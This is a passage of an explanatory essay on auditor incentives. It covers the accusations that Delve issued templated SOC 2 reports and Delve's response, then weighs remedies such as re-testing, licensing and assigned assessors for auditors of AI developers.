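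Shared test results would be more serious than shared descriptions. The drafts included 259 type 2 reports, which cover whether controls worked over a period. DeepDelver says that all 259 gave the same reasons for not testing certain controls, including that no customer had ended its contract and no important staff role had changed. Even if each company had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers, the chance that all 259 did would be only about 7%. Some drafts also contained the auditor's conclusions before the company being audited had described its system.

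Delve denies the accusations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says it gives customers a draft to edit, and independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. It attributes the overlap to standard templates, some of which come from auditors. Customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. Delve also says its ready-made policies and board minutes are only starting points.

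Both sides therefore agree that Delve supplied draft reports, and they mainly dispute what happened next. If the auditors tested each customer's controls and corrected the drafts, much of the shared wording would be harmless. DeepDelver compared drafts with the final reports of some customers and says nothing changed except the signature. This is worrying, but a few examples chosen by an accuser don't establish what happened in hundreds of other audits. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) also treats the allegations as unproven.

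Delve's chief executive later admitted that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik says that Delve was removing some audit firms, halting automation that interacted with audits, and offering customers free re-audits. He also blames a cyberattack by someone who bought Delve's product under false pretences, and says the posts contain fabricated claims and data taken out of context. How the files were obtained doesn't establish whether they are genuine, and the offer of re-audits doesn't prove that the original audits were false.

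The price DeepDelver describes was low, as it was for the audits in Gujarat. Delve reportedly asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, then agreed to $6,000 and added the ISO 27001 security certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, the customer would have paid only $30 an hour for it. However, startups sometimes sell at a loss to win customers, so a low price is only a warning sign.

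The customer was also partly responsible, because it wanted the certificate more than an accurate account of its security. DeepDelver says that their own company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them.

Some customers left Delve after the accusations became public. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced moves to rival platforms. Scape told its customers in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls operated independently of Delve and that it was reviewing its position. According to WeMoral, the startup investor Y Combinator, an early backer of Delve, also cut ties with the company. Reputation therefore mattered a great deal after the leak, but by then Delve had more than 1,700 customers by its own count.

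The technology site Analytics Drift reported that neither regulators nor the AICPA had begun formal action against Delve by 4 April 2026. A day later, plaintiffs suing over a data breach at Mercor, which recruits people to train AI models, filed an amended complaint in a Texas federal court. ComplianceHub lists Delve among the defendants in the proposed class action. Neither the complaint nor the leak establishes that Delve or its auditors broke the law.

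### Who checks AI auditors?

The White House accord sets no test of an auditor's independence, so the most lenient evaluators could win the work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's commentary on the accord, similarly argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them. Desai worries that a developer could dispute a serious finding or press the evaluator to narrow the scope of the evaluation.

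A common safeguard is to ban fees that depend on the audit's findings, as Illinois has done for audits of frontier developers. The ban only partly removes the incentive to report favorable findings, because an auditor can still lose next year's contract over unfavorable ones and has few other developers to turn to.

On the other hand, researchers and journalists will probably study a published audit of a frontier developer closely, and a serious accident could expose a lenient auditor. The pressure towards leniency could therefore be greatest for ordinary AI products, where no single report attracts much attention.

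### What each remedy costs

Passing a firm that should fail becomes less attractive if the firm can't choose a lenient assessor, if readers can recognise bad work, or if the assessor expects to lose more from giving a false pass. Most remedies also make assessment slower or more expensive.

| Remedy | What it changes | Cost in supply |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Buyers can see which assessors a recognised body has approved | New assessors must wait for approval |
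| Licences | Unapproved assessors can't sell, and bad ones can lose their business | A slow licensing body can block the whole market |
| An auditor of auditors | Someone is more likely to find bad work | Small firms may leave because of the extra cost |
| Assigned assessors | The assessed firm can't shop for leniency | The assigned assessor may lack the right expertise |
| Pooled fees | The assessed firm no longer controls payment | Few assessors will take part if the fee is too low |
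| Re-testing | A false result is more likely to come to light | Assessors spend time repeating work |
| Auditor liability | A false pass costs the assessor more | Assessors may avoid risky clients or narrow their scope |

Britain has started by addressing assessors' skills. In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT plans a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of skills and competencies, as steps towards professional certification. These steps should help buyers avoid incompetent assessors without immediately restricting who can enter the market. But they don't change who chooses or pays the assessor. Gujarat's auditors had science degrees and official certificates, and they still reported false readings.

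One of the proposals in Congress includes licensing, which adds the threat of losing all future business. That threat works only if bad auditors expect to be caught. In the earlier example, a false pass was worth $50,000 to the assessor, so with a 1% chance of discovery, the penalty must exceed $5 million to deter it. If someone re-tests a random fifth of reports and catches every false pass among them, a penalty just over $250,000 is enough, which even a small firm might be able to pay.

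AI could be easier to re-test than factory pollution. The smoke an auditor measured has gone by the time an engineer visits, but a developer can keep the exact version of a model the auditor tested. Models may answer the same question differently each time, so the second tester would have to compare results over many runs. The tester would also need access to the developer's secrets. Re-testing wouldn't show whether the auditor had interviewed staff properly. Re-testing a fifth of evaluations would add up to a fifth more testing, which matters when evaluators are scarce.

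An inspector such as the PCAOB can examine more than test results, but its demands may drive out small audit firms. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors left the American public-company market after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Those that left tended to do lower-quality work, so readers of audit reports may not have lost much. The loss could be greater in AI, where a few specialists may have skills that nobody else has.

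Assigning assessors and pooling fees address the conflict of interest most directly. Once the fee in Gujarat covered the cost of the work, more auditors wanted to join the scheme than it could use, which is encouraging for the supply of assessors. Setting a fair fee would be harder for frontier AI, where audits vary much more in cost. Random assignment could also send a specialist in biological risks to examine a developer's computer security. A body that matched assessors to developers could avoid this, but it would need enough expertise to match them well.

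Reforms of this kind are rare. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a system for assigning rating agencies to certain bonds, but the SEC never adopted one. Gujarat, however, began randomly assigning its environmental auditors in 2015.

For ordinary AI certificates, random re-tests with published results and a real penalty look like the best place to start, because vendors could still choose among many assessors. The case for assigned assessors is stronger for frontier developers, because the work would require only a few contracts and a false pass could harm many people. Either approach would probably improve honesty more than another code of ethics would.

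### When auditors ask for stricter rules

Established audit firms would profit from a rule that kept out cheaper rivals, whether or not their own work was any better. If those rivals would otherwise take $10 million a year of business on which the established firms earn a 20% margin, the rule would be worth $2 million a year to them. But a careful auditor facing dishonest competition would ask for the same rule, so its self-interest doesn't make the argument for the rule wrong.

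The kind of rule a firm supports is more informative. Requirements for licences or many years of experience protect firms that already have them. Random re-tests could embarrass an established firm as easily as a new one, and if assessors were assigned, it could no longer count on keeping its clients. Desai calls for independent quality reviews, which would also apply to her own firm, and warns that very expensive assessments would exclude smaller developers. Her other recommendations are minimum qualifications, transparent methods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. None of these would stop developers from choosing and paying their own assessors.
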